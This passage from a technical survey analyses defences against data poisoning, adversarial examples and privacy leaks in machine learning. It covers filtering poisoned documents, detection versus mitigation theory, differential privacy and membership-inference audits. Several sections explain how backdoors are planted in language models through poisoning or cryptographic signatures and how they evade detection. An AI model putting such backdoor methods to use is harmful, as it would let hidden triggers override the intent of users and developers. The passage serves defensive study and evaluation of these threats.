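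A filter's success rate is of little use unless the developer also knows how many poisoned documents there were. If the filter catches a share $r$ of $N$ poisoned documents, $(1-r)N$ remain. To leave 250 poisoned documents in the training set, the attacker has to plant $250/(1-r)$.

| Share caught by the filter | Left from 2,000 poisoned documents | Needed for 250 to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 1,250 |
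| 87.5% | 250 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 20 | 25,000 |

If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents instead of 80%, the attacker must plant 20 times as many to get the same number through. But a developer who finds 1,600 poisoned documents can't tell from that number whether 20 or 400 remain. The developer can estimate the filter's success rate by adding harmless test documents that resemble the poison and counting how many it catches. This helps only if the attacker's documents are about as easy to find as the test documents.

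False alarms matter less when flagged documents are simply removed than when someone has to investigate each one. If clean documents have the same average length as the poisoned ones, the largest training set contains about 155 million documents. A false-positive rate of 1% would remove about 1.5 million clean documents along with the 1,600 poisoned ones. A developer can probably spare 1% of its text. But the list of removed documents would be nearly useless as evidence of who planted the poison, because only about one in a thousand would be poisoned.

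The comparison between 400 and 250 points to a risk but doesn't predict that an attack would succeed. The experiment shows only that the threshold for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more examples to learn. Documents full of random tokens should also be fairly easy to filter out, so the 400 that get past a good filter may be subtler and perhaps less effective.

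Souly and colleagues found the same general pattern with other attacks, including one that made a model switch from English to German and another that made chatbots comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on poisoned examples. When they increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to attacks that produce gibberish, although the thresholds differed between attacks.

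They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into a usable assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models of up to 4 billion parameters through several later stages of training. In these tests, 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, a far larger share than in the 250-document attack. In one test, the backdoor's average success rate in the largest model rose from 1.1% after pretraining to 12.5% after the final stage. The three runs ranged from 1.9% to 22.4%, and another kind of poison hardly worked. These rates are low, but they show that a developer can't rely on later training to remove the poison that a filter missed.

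## Is detecting contamination easier than repairing it?

Theoretical results suggest that whether detection is easier than repair depends on the kind of contamination. The general reason to expect detection to be easier is that a detector only has to flag a photograph as contaminated, while a repair method has to find the right label. For slightly altered images, detection is easier in the sense that it can handle alterations twice as large as repair can. Some backdoors, however, can be removed even though they can't be detected. These results depend on assumptions that real systems often don't meet.

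### From a reliable detector to a reliable classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a good detector and unlimited computing power could build a good classifier. His detector is a classifier $f$ that can either name a class or reject the image, which he writes as $\bot$. It is reliable up to distance $\epsilon$ on a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$ if

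$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat{x})\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon.$$

In other words, it labels the clean image correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the limit. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

Suppose a detector is reliable on a photograph of a stop sign for changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and an attacker changes the photograph by up to 4. Tramèr's classifier first runs the detector on the altered photograph. If the detector accepts it, the classifier returns the detector's label, which must be "stop" because the change is smaller than 8. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all the photographs within 4 levels of the altered one for one that the detector accepts, and returns that photograph's label.

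There is always something to find, because the original photograph is within 4 levels and the detector accepts it. The search may come across a different photograph, $x'$, but its label is also right. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

so $x'$ is at most 8 levels from the original. The detector is reliable at that distance and accepted $x'$, so it must have labelled it "stop". The classifier doesn't need to know which photograph was the original.

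If the detector is reliable on 90% of images for changes of up to 8 levels, the new classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 90% for changes of up to 4 levels. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images.

The search is the impractical part. Each of the 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 photograph could be up to 4 levels higher or lower, so the number of photographs to search has more than 2,900 digits. A program could follow gradients, as attacks do, instead of checking every photograph, but no practical method is sure to find one that a neural network detector accepts.

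Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier that is reliable for changes of up to 4 levels can be turned into a detector for changes of up to 8. The detector rejects a photograph if the classifier gives a different label to any image within 4 levels of it. If an attacker changes a stop sign by 8 levels and the result passes this test, the image halfway between the original and the altered photograph is within 4 levels of both. The classifier is reliable at that distance from the original, so it labels the halfway image "stop". The altered photograph passed the test, so it must have the same label. This detector also needs an impractical search, and it rejects some clean images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

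Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise turns 000 into 110, the receiver knows something is wrong, because 110 is not a valid message. But the nearest valid message is 111, so choosing the nearest one gives the wrong answer. If noise changes only one digit, to 100, the nearest valid message is 000, which is right. The code can detect two errors but correct only one. Tramèr's search corresponds to choosing the nearest valid message.

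The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances do, but the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not. The theorem therefore doesn't cover patches such as stickers on a stop sign. The proof also requires the detector to be reliable against every alteration within the limit, including untried ones.

### What published detectors were claiming

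Tramèr used the theorem to check published results for 14 detectors, comparing each detector with the best classifier he knew of at half the distance. In 12 cases, the detector's results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows five of the comparisons. In the third column, an altered image counts as a success if the detector either rejects it or labels it correctly.

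| Images | Detector's limit | Detector's claimed success, at least | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | $L_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet (feature squeezing) | $L_2$, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Many developers reported only separate error rates, so Tramèr subtracted their sum from 100%. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and others misclassified 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, missed up to 19% of attacks and falsely flagged up to 20% of clean images. That leaves an accuracy of at least 56%, while the best classifier reached only 10% against changes half as large. The same detector's results on digits were even less plausible, because the changes allowed were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image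 of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

Tramèr's argument doesn't prove that any of these detectors fails. The implied classifiers would need an enormous amount of computation for each answer, which could conceivably make them very robust. But he knew of no way to do this, and the evidence at the time suggested that robustness was limited by training data rather than computing power. The implied classifiers need no more training data than the detectors. So either the detectors' developers had made a major breakthrough in classification without noticing, or their results were wrong. The second is more likely, because most of the developers hadn't tested their detectors against adaptive attackers, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Robust classifiers have improved since 2021, so some of the gaps in the table would now be smaller.

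Weak attacks can't inflate certified results, which fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% with a limit of 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Detection and mitigation as formal definitions

Tramèr's theorem applies only to small alterations, but an attacker who writes prompts for a language model can send anything. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared the two kinds of defence without limiting the size of the alteration. They defined "defence by detection" and "defence by mitigation" as exchanges between a defender and an attacker who both have limited resources. A successful defence must not degrade the model's performance on ordinary inputs too much. In April 2025,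 they claimed that the two were equivalent for classification, but that one generative task could be defended by mitigation but not by detection. In July, they added a second such task.

The October 2026 version by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss has a new title, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, and a new main question, which is when a single attack can fool every defender with limited resources. The terms have also changed, and an "adversarial defence" now seems to correspond to defence by detection, and an "active adversarial defence" to defence by mitigation.

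Under the 2026 definitions, the defender trains and publishes a model, along with a rule for flagging suspicious questions. The rule may depend on a secret random string. The attacker studies the model and sends a batch of questions. In an adversarial defence, the published model answers them, while in an active defence, the defender does more work after seeing the questions and uses it to answer them. Either defence succeeds if most of the answers are right, or if the rule flags the attacker's questions at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones.

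This is a weak kind of detection. If the rule flags 1% of ordinary questions and 3% of the attacker's, the defender has succeeded. But the defender still can't tell which questions are malicious, so an operator could shut the system down but not filter out the attack.

For classification, an active defence offers no fundamental advantage. Suppose the published model labels a photograph "speed limit" and the slower active defence labels it "stop". Only one label can be correct, so the disagreement can serve as a warning. Gluch and colleagues use this to turn any active defence into an ordinary one. During training, the defender secretly tosses a coin to decide whether the new defence will flag the questions the active defence would flag or those on which the active defence and the published model disagree. The new defence takes as much computation as the active one, and the difference in flagging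 rates may be only half as large. The reverse conversion is easy, because an ordinary defence is an active one that does no extra computation.

So the 2025 equivalence remains, but now as part of a discussion of why the generative result doesn't extend to classification. The main theorem for classification is that every learnable task has either an attack that works against all much weaker defenders or a defence that works against all much weaker attackers. "Much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's resources.

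The guaranteed difference in flagging rates can be very small. In one example, the defence ensures that either the model gets at most 25% of the attacker's questions wrong or the flagging rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule normally flags 1% of questions, noticing a difference that small would take several million questions.

### A task that allows mitigation but not detection

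Relying on disagreements fails when a question has many right answers. Two good summaries of the same document will differ, so their differences don't show that either is wrong. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task that exploits this.

The task is based on a long calculation that has to be done one step at a time. Each question gives the position reached after $\ell$ steps, with a short proof that the position is genuine. An answer is correct if it gives a genuine position at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further on, again with a proof. For example, if the question gives the position after 100 steps, the answer can be any genuine position from step 110 onward. Ordinary questions come from very early in the calculation. Half of them are encrypted, so the defender can't see which step they come from.

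Training a model to answer ordinary questions is simple. The defender runs the calculation for a while and stores a few later positions, which are right answers to all the early questions. To attack the model, the attacker asks it a question and then keeps using its latest answer as the next question. Each right answer is further along in the calculation. Starting from the first step, about 2,000 right answers would take the attacker past step 1,000,000. If the defender could run only a million steps during training, the model must give a wrong answer by around that point. The attacker then encrypts the question that the model got wrong and sends it. The rule can't flag it because it looks like any other encrypted question.

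An active defender can start from the position in the question and continue the calculation. At step 1,000,000, this takes 1,000 more steps, a thousandth of the training work. The defender can do this without knowing the position because the encryption scheme allows calculations on encrypted data.

The published model can't do the same because Gluch and colleagues limit it to far fewer than 1,000 steps per answer. If the model had more time, the defender could publish the active defence as the model, removing the difference between the two. The flagging rule has enough time to work out a right answer, but comparing that answer with the model's wouldn't help, because two right answers can differ.

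A second version of the task limits data instead of time. Each training example contains a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. To answer a question, the defender must prove that it has seen enough different signatures. An active defender succeeds by collecting a few more examples after the attack arrives.

Both results depend on unproven but widely studied cryptographic assumptions. Both need identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The first also needs calculations that can't be sped up by working in parallel, and short proofs that can be updated after every step. The second also needs unforgeable signatures, and short proofs that reveal nothing about the signatures except that the defender has them.

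It is hard to say how much this matters for real generative models, because people don't use chatbots to continue encrypted calculations. Gluch and colleagues see their result as formal support for experiments in which reasoning models resisted more attacks when they ran for longer. But the connection is loose, because their active defender does a separate calculation and doesn't use the published model. They also cite tests of defences that do extra computation on each input, such as purification. None of the defences tested did better than a fixed model against adaptive attackers.

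### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A malicious developer can hide a backdoor in a model much better than an attacker can hide changes to a finished model's input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to make detecting such a backdoor as hard as breaking modern cryptography.

Suppose a tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developer could sell tax evaders a way to avoid being flagged. For any return, the developer alone could work out a small change, such as abbreviating "133 East 64th Street" in a particular way, that would make the model approve it.

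A developer can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in a model. The model checks whether small details of its input form a valid signature, and if they do, it gives the answer the developer wants. Producing such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, so an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't distinguish the model from one without the backdoor. This works for any classifier, but an auditor who can read the model's code might notice the check.

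For one family of models, an auditor can't detect a backdoor even with full access to the architecture, parameters and training data. These models put each input through a fixed set of random calculations, called random features, and learn only how to combine the results. A developer can plant the backdoor by tampering with the random numbers, while still using the agreed data and training algorithm.

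Achieving this mathematical rigour meant focusing on relatively simple models, as Quanta Magazine (2023) pointed out. The stronger result rules out a scanner that works on every possible model, unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. It doesn't show that a backdoor in a large language model could escape every scanner that examines its parameters.

Both constructions also require control over the model or its training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison data has fewer options. Suppose the attacker teaches a model a secret rule by labelling examples according to whether they contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

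Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one case, the secret was a single position in the text, and the attacker and the defender improved together as they got more examples. In another, the secret was so complex that learning the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem, and neither did better than chance.

The defender needs access to the model's parameters and a representative set of inputs that contain the trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no such inputs, though a company investigating an attack might. Kaneko's theorem also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

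### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

One auto-repair method removes even undetectable backdoors from some models. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, pick a random number, say 57, and calculate

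$$(20+57)+(30-57)=77+(-27)=50.$$

This takes three operations. In the worst case, at least one of them goes wrong 45% of the time, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with many different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which sums the calculator gets wrong.

A similar method works for a model that should compute a linear function, even if an attacker chose where it goes wrong. Suppose the correct output for inputs $a$ and $b$ is $3a+2b$, though the user doesn't know the coefficients. The user wants the output for $(4,4)$, which should be 20, but a backdoor makes the model return 90. The user draws a random straight line through $(4,4)$ and queries the model at two other points on it, such as $(6,5)$ and $(8,6)$. The model returns 28 and 36. The three points are evenly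 spaced and the output rises by 8 between the last two, so the correct output for $(4,4)$ is $28-8=20$.

The attacker may have corrupted some of the other points too, so the user repeats this with many lines and takes the median. If 5% of the model's answers are bad and each line uses two points, at most about 10% of the lines give a bad result, which has little effect on the median.

Each point, considered separately, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of possible inputs. Otherwise, the attacker could concentrate the bad answers where the user is most likely to look. Picking points evenly along the line would select too many near the centre. In a 20-dimensional ball, half of each line from the centre lies within half the radius, but only about one millionth of the volume does. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore choose points further out more often, by exactly the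 amount needed to correct for this.

Randomised smoothing also queries the model at other points, but only near the original input. The attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with hardly any effect on the model's average accuracy. Corrupting enough points across the entire range would make the model noticeably inaccurate.

The method doesn't work for every function. The table shows the kinds it covers.

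| Function the model should be calculating | How the user gets a clean answer | Assumption about the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Two points on a random line, repeated | Spread evenly over a bounded convex region |
| Polynomial of degree $d$ | $d+1$ points on a random line, repeated | Spread evenly over a bounded convex region |
| Certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees | Building a new model | All combinations equally likely |

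In the last case, the function is a weighted sum of simple patterns, and each pattern that matters has a fairly large weight. The user queries the suspect model to find those patterns, then builds a new model by estimating their weights from trusted examples. The backdoor has almost no effect on the new model, because the user relies on the suspect model only to narrow the search. For some of these functions, this is faster than any known way of learning from examples alone.

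The true labels must also follow such a function closely, and the attacker must not control them. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a few trusted examples. The user doesn't need to assume anything else about the model or see its parameters.

The basic method for linear functions needs a very precise model because errors can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the model has to be 20,000 times as precise as the answer the user needs. A better version needs much less precision, but it requires trusted examples and assumes that any noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree $d$ with $n$ inputs, the growth is on the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which is about 700 million for degree 3 and 100 inputs.

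The guarantee is only that the result is close to one the defender could have obtained from a clean model, not that it is correct. A backdoor therefore can't move the result far, but with the basic linear method, the attacker can still choose where it falls within the remaining margin of error.

Nobody has shown how to do this for photographs of road signs. The same method would require working out the label of one photograph from the labels of several random ones. In their lecture notes *Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann (2026) list the same question about natural language as an open problem.

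### Poison that is hard to detect or hard to repair

The theory concerns the best possible attacker, but experiments on ordinary data poisoning suggest that attackers face a trade-off. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that harder-to-detect attacks are easier to repair, and that attacks that survive repair are easier to detect. The paper calls these properties undetectability and robustness, so a "robust" backdoor is one that survives attempts to remove it.

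This helps defenders who use both detection and repair. It also fits Shan and colleagues' tests of tracing, in which disguising poisoned images made the attack less effective. A plausible explanation is that a backdoor needs a strong, consistent signal in the training data to survive retraining, and such a signal is easier for a filter to find.

The repair method in *Pick your Poison* removed backdoors using trusted examples equal to 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% for ImageNet. The model lost less than 2% of its accuracy on clean images. On larger models trained on more data, such as OpenAI's image classifier CLIP, attacks were easier to detect but harder to repair. For those models, a detector may well correctly identify an attack that the usual repair can't fix.

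The trade-off is an experimental finding about particular attacks and defences. *Pick your Poison* also reports that an attacker who can change the model's parameters directly is much more dangerous than one who can only poison its data. The trade-off is therefore somewhat reassuring for a company that trains its own model on internet data, but a company that buys a trained model from an unknown source shouldn't rely on it.

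## How do the three strategies apply to leaks of private data?

Wei and Liu apply their three classes to privacy leaks but don't cite a privacy defence as an example of any of them, so the mapping of defences to classes here is an interpretation. Suppose a hospital trains a language model on doctors' letters. Someone types the start of a letter, and the model completes it with a real patient's diagnosis. Nothing in the original letter needs correcting, so a repair has to make the model reveal less.

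Differential privacy is auto-repair, and a leakage audit is auto-detection. Masking names before training, blocking memorised answers and unlearning particular letters are all detect-then-repair, because someone must first identify what to remove.

### What differential privacy promises

Imagine that the hospital trains its model twice, once with a certain patient's letter and once without it. If the two models are almost indistinguishable, nobody can learn much about that letter from either. Training involves random choices, so the formal definition compares probabilities. A training program $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

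$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

For example, $S$ could be the set of all models that complete the patient's letter correctly. Then $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely the letter can make it that training will produce such a model, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

With an $\varepsilon$ of 2, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4. Leaving $\delta$ aside, an attacker who thought it 50% likely that the letter was in the training data can become at most 88% sure by studying the model. The limit is 52.5% with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. It is 99.97% with an $\varepsilon$ of 8, so the guarantee rules out very little, although the actual leak may be much smaller.

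The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which changes how the program calculates each update. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_i \cdot \min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|\nabla_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2\mathbf{I})\right)$$

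Here $\nabla_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If $C$ is 1, clipping shortens an unusual letter's gradient from length 5 to 1 but leaves an ordinary letter's gradient of length 0.4 unchanged. Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise could hide the most unusual letter. The developer then adds up the privacy loss over all the updates to get the final $\varepsilon$.

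### VaultGemma and its cost in accuracy

Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the model has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about one in nine billion. Each update used about 518,000 text sequences, and the noise in any direction had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. This noise is large enough to obscure one sequence's contribution, but it is much smaller than the combined contribution of hundreds of thousands of sequences that push the model in the same direction.

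Google's researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised passages, even counting near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some.

The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a fact. Some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times. Each copy counts separately, so the limit for $k$ copies of a record is $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the limit for seven copies is 14, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, so the guarantee would be almost meaningless for a letter that appeared seven times.

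The model's accuracy also suffered. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma and other models write encyclopedia articles, then used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The last two rows of the table show the average percentage of correct claims. The first three rows show Google's own results on standard tests.

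| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible next sentence | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Gemma 3 also has newer training data and methods, which account for some of the gap. An older Gemma model trained on the same data as VaultGemma scored 50.3 on the science articles, but it has twice as many parameters. Neither comparison isolates the effect of differential privacy, though both suggest that the effect is large.

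The science result is the most informative. VaultGemma had probably seen those Wikipedia articles, which were written after GPT-2's training data ended, yet the two models scored about the same. Differential privacy can't distinguish a rare private fact from a rare public one. It suppresses both a patient's diagnosis and the details of an obscure drug because few training examples contain either.

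Ramesh and colleagues also taught a small model invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or less, it learned none of the invented facts, even those it had seen 900 times. The model and its training data were small and artificial, so these thresholds may not apply to large models. Across the experiments, differentially private models tended to make false statements where they lacked facts, which would be a serious problem in a hospital.

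### Joint training can leak before anyone adds noise

Federated learning seems private because each hospital keeps its letters or scans and sends only updates. But an attacker who obtains a gradient can often reconstruct the data behind it. The attacker starts with a random or patterned image $x'$, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image to solve

$$\min_{x'} \|\nabla L(x') - Z\|_2,$$

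where $Z$ is the stolen gradient. As the two gradients converge, $x'$ usually comes to look like the original. Wei and Liu tested three such attacks on gradients calculated from single images. The fastest attack reconstructed every handwritten digit and every face, and 97.3% of CIFAR-10 images, in fewer than 30 steps on average.

Differential privacy prevents this only if the noise is added before the attacker gets the gradient. Many federated systems add noise only once per round, after each participant has finished training. The final model can therefore have a differential privacy guarantee even though the gradients on each participant's computer are unprotected. The table summarises Wei and Liu's assessment of which thefts each protection prevents.

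| Protection | Gradient of one example | Finished update at the hospital | Update at the server | Queries to the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server adds noise | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each hospital adds noise after training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each hospital adds noise to every example's gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure multiparty computation | No | No | Yes | No |

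Secure multiparty computation is a cryptographic method that lets the server combine updates without reading them. It doesn't change the final model, which may still produce the rest of a patient's letter when given the opening.

The first "yes" in the top row overstates the protection. If the server adds the noise, its operator can read the raw updates first, so the noise protects the hospitals only from people who see the updates later. Even when noise is added to every example, Wei and Liu found that some settings that satisfy the formal definition don't stop reconstruction.

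Noise can also interfere with other defences. Wei and Liu show a case in which the noise added for differential privacy makes the separate clusters of poisoned and honest updates overlap. They present this as a benefit because the noise weakens the poison, but the overlap would also make it harder for a server to find and expel attackers by grouping their updates, as STDLens does.

### Auditing with planted canaries

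A developer can measure leakage by planting artificial records, called canaries, in the training data. The developer must also create a second set in the same way but leave it out. If the model responds differently to the two sets, it must have retained something about the planted canaries.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used 3,000 canaries in each set to audit a model with 12 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. They gave each canary $c$ the score

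$$s(c) = \log \Pr(c \mid \text{fine-tuned model}) - \log \Pr(c \mid \text{original model}).$$

The subtraction matters because some sentences are likely under any language model. A high score means fine-tuning made this particular text more likely. A harder test checked whether the model could produce the next ten tokens of a canary when given the first 50.

Suppose a threshold on this score flags 900 of the 3,000 planted canaries and 30 of the 3,000 others. The true-positive rate is 30% and the false-positive rate 1%. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits private examples placed in a model's prompt, gives the usual conversion into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$:

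$$\max\left\{\log\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}},\; \log\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}\right\}$$

Here the larger term is $\log 30$, or about 3.4. If the developer had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 2, the audit would be strong evidence of a mistake, perhaps a bug in the code that adds the noise. But a result of 0.5 wouldn't prove that the true value was below 2, since a better attack might give a higher result.

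The choice of canaries affects an audit's result. Random strings of characters stand out, but a small fine-tuning adapter may be unable to learn them, so an audit that uses them can understate the leak. Mitchell and colleagues instead had a language model write imitation emails at a high "temperature", a setting that makes unusual word choices more likely. These canaries gave stronger attacks than earlier designs. They contain no private data, so developers can read them and plant several copies of each to see how repetition affects the leak.

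Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic data. A hospital might keep its model secret and publish only artificial letters written by it. An auditor then trains another model on these letters and checks whether it assigns higher probability to the planted canaries than to the others. This test detected leaks that comparisons of individual words and phrases had missed. Publishing synthetic letters instead of the model gives an attacker less information, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

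### A weak membership result is limited reassurance

An auditor can also run membership inference on real records. The simplest versions do poorly on language models. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), older attacks had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.59, where 0.5 is random guessing. These results left it unclear whether the models leaked little or the attacks were weak.

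In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models. For each record, some of these models had trained on it and some hadn't. The attack compares the target model's error on the record with the errors of both groups to determine which group the target fits better.

The attack did only modestly better than guessing. Among models trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to their size, the highest AUROC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. Repeating the training data made the attack much more effective. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.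 This suggests a greater risk in fine-tuning, where developers often train on a small, sensitive dataset several times.

These are probably the best measurements available for pretrained language models, and they are fairly reassuring about the average record but less so about the worst case. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a record's membership and how easily they could extract its text. A model can therefore pass a membership audit and still reproduce somebody's letter. The attack also required 128 reference models for each target, which would be too expensive for a leading commercial model.

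### Watching for model theft

Someone can also steal the model itself by sending it thousands of questions and training a copy on its answers. The operator can watch for this because the thief has to use the operator's service. Wei and Liu describe PRADA, which monitors each customer's successive queries and flags customers whose queries don't follow a bell curve in the measure it uses. Ordinary customers' queries tend to follow one, while queries designed to copy a model often don't.

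An alarm could justify slowing down or suspending an account. Wei and Liu point out that an adaptive attacker will try to steal the model with as few queries as possible, and a patient one could also spread the queries over many accounts. They give no detection rates for PRADA, so its value against such attackers is uncertain. Monitoring can't detect anything once a company has published its model's parameters, because people can then run the model on their own computers.

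Two other defences go beyond detection. One gives wrong answers to queries that don't resemble normal use, which spoils the thief's training data but also misleads any honest customer with an unusual question. The other trains the model to respond to certain inputs in a distinctive way that a copy will inherit. This response, called a watermark, can help prove a theft, but only after it has happened.

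### Masking, blocking and what gets through

The hospital could remove personal details before training by using a program to replace names, addresses and dates of birth in the letters with placeholders. If a million letters contain three such details each and the program finds 99% of them, 30,000 remain. The program may also leave clues that identify a patient without a name, such as "the town's only female fire chief". Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 to argue that simple anonymisation offers too little protection.

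Google filtered certain personal information out of the Gemma 2 training data and used the same filters for VaultGemma. The ordinary Gemma models still memorised some of their training text. Much of that text may have been harmless, but the models could also memorise private details that the filters missed, so filtering alone isn't reliable protection.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied what happens to such leftovers. They fine-tuned language models on text containing email addresses that each appeared once, then gave the models 25,000 unrelated prompts and searched the output for the addresses. Some addresses that they couldn't extract at first became extractable after the model had trained on other people's similar names. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses.

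When Borkar and colleagues removed the later text that contained the same names and repeated that stage of training, 167 of 177 such addresses were no longer extractable. Targeted removal worked well here, but the researchers already knew which addresses to protect. A hospital would have to guess which of its remaining details might become extractable. Adding more personal data also increased the extraction of other people's data, by up to 7.5 times.

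Blocking acts on the model's answers. The operator compares each answer with the training text and withholds any that contains a long match. This stops word-for-word copying, but a paraphrase can still reveal a diagnosis. A filter that requires 50 matching tokens in a row also misses a 50-token passage with one word changed. The filter may itself leak information. If an attacker who has part of a letter asks the model to repeat it, a refusal would suggest that the letter was in the training data. As with query monitoring, someone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter.

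### The privacy onion effect

If an audit shows that certain records are exposed, deleting them and retraining the model removes their influence entirely, but this repair can expose other people's records.

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, used membership inference to rank the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 by how exposed they were. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the attack identified 1.5% of the training images. Most of these were among the 5,000 most exposed images, and the attack identified only 0.1% of the other 45,000.

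They then deleted the 5,000 and trained new models on the rest. If the remaining images had stayed as safe as before, the rate would have been 0.1%, but it was 0.6%. Deletion cut the overall rate by a factor of about two instead of 15, and many images that had been safe were exposed.

The researchers call this the onion effect because removing one layer reveals another. It happens because a record's exposure depends on the other records in the data. Suppose two patients in the hospital's data have the same rare disease. The model can learn about the disease from either patient's letter, so neither letter has much influence. If one patient withdraws, the other's letter becomes the only example, and the model's behaviour depends on it much more.

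Carlini and colleagues checked several other explanations. Deleting 5,000 random images didn't produce the effect, so it wasn't caused by having less data. Measurement noise and duplicate images didn't cause it either. The team also replaced the deleted images with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled ones, to see whether the model had been using its freed capacity to memorise new images. The remaining images were just as exposed as without the replacements.

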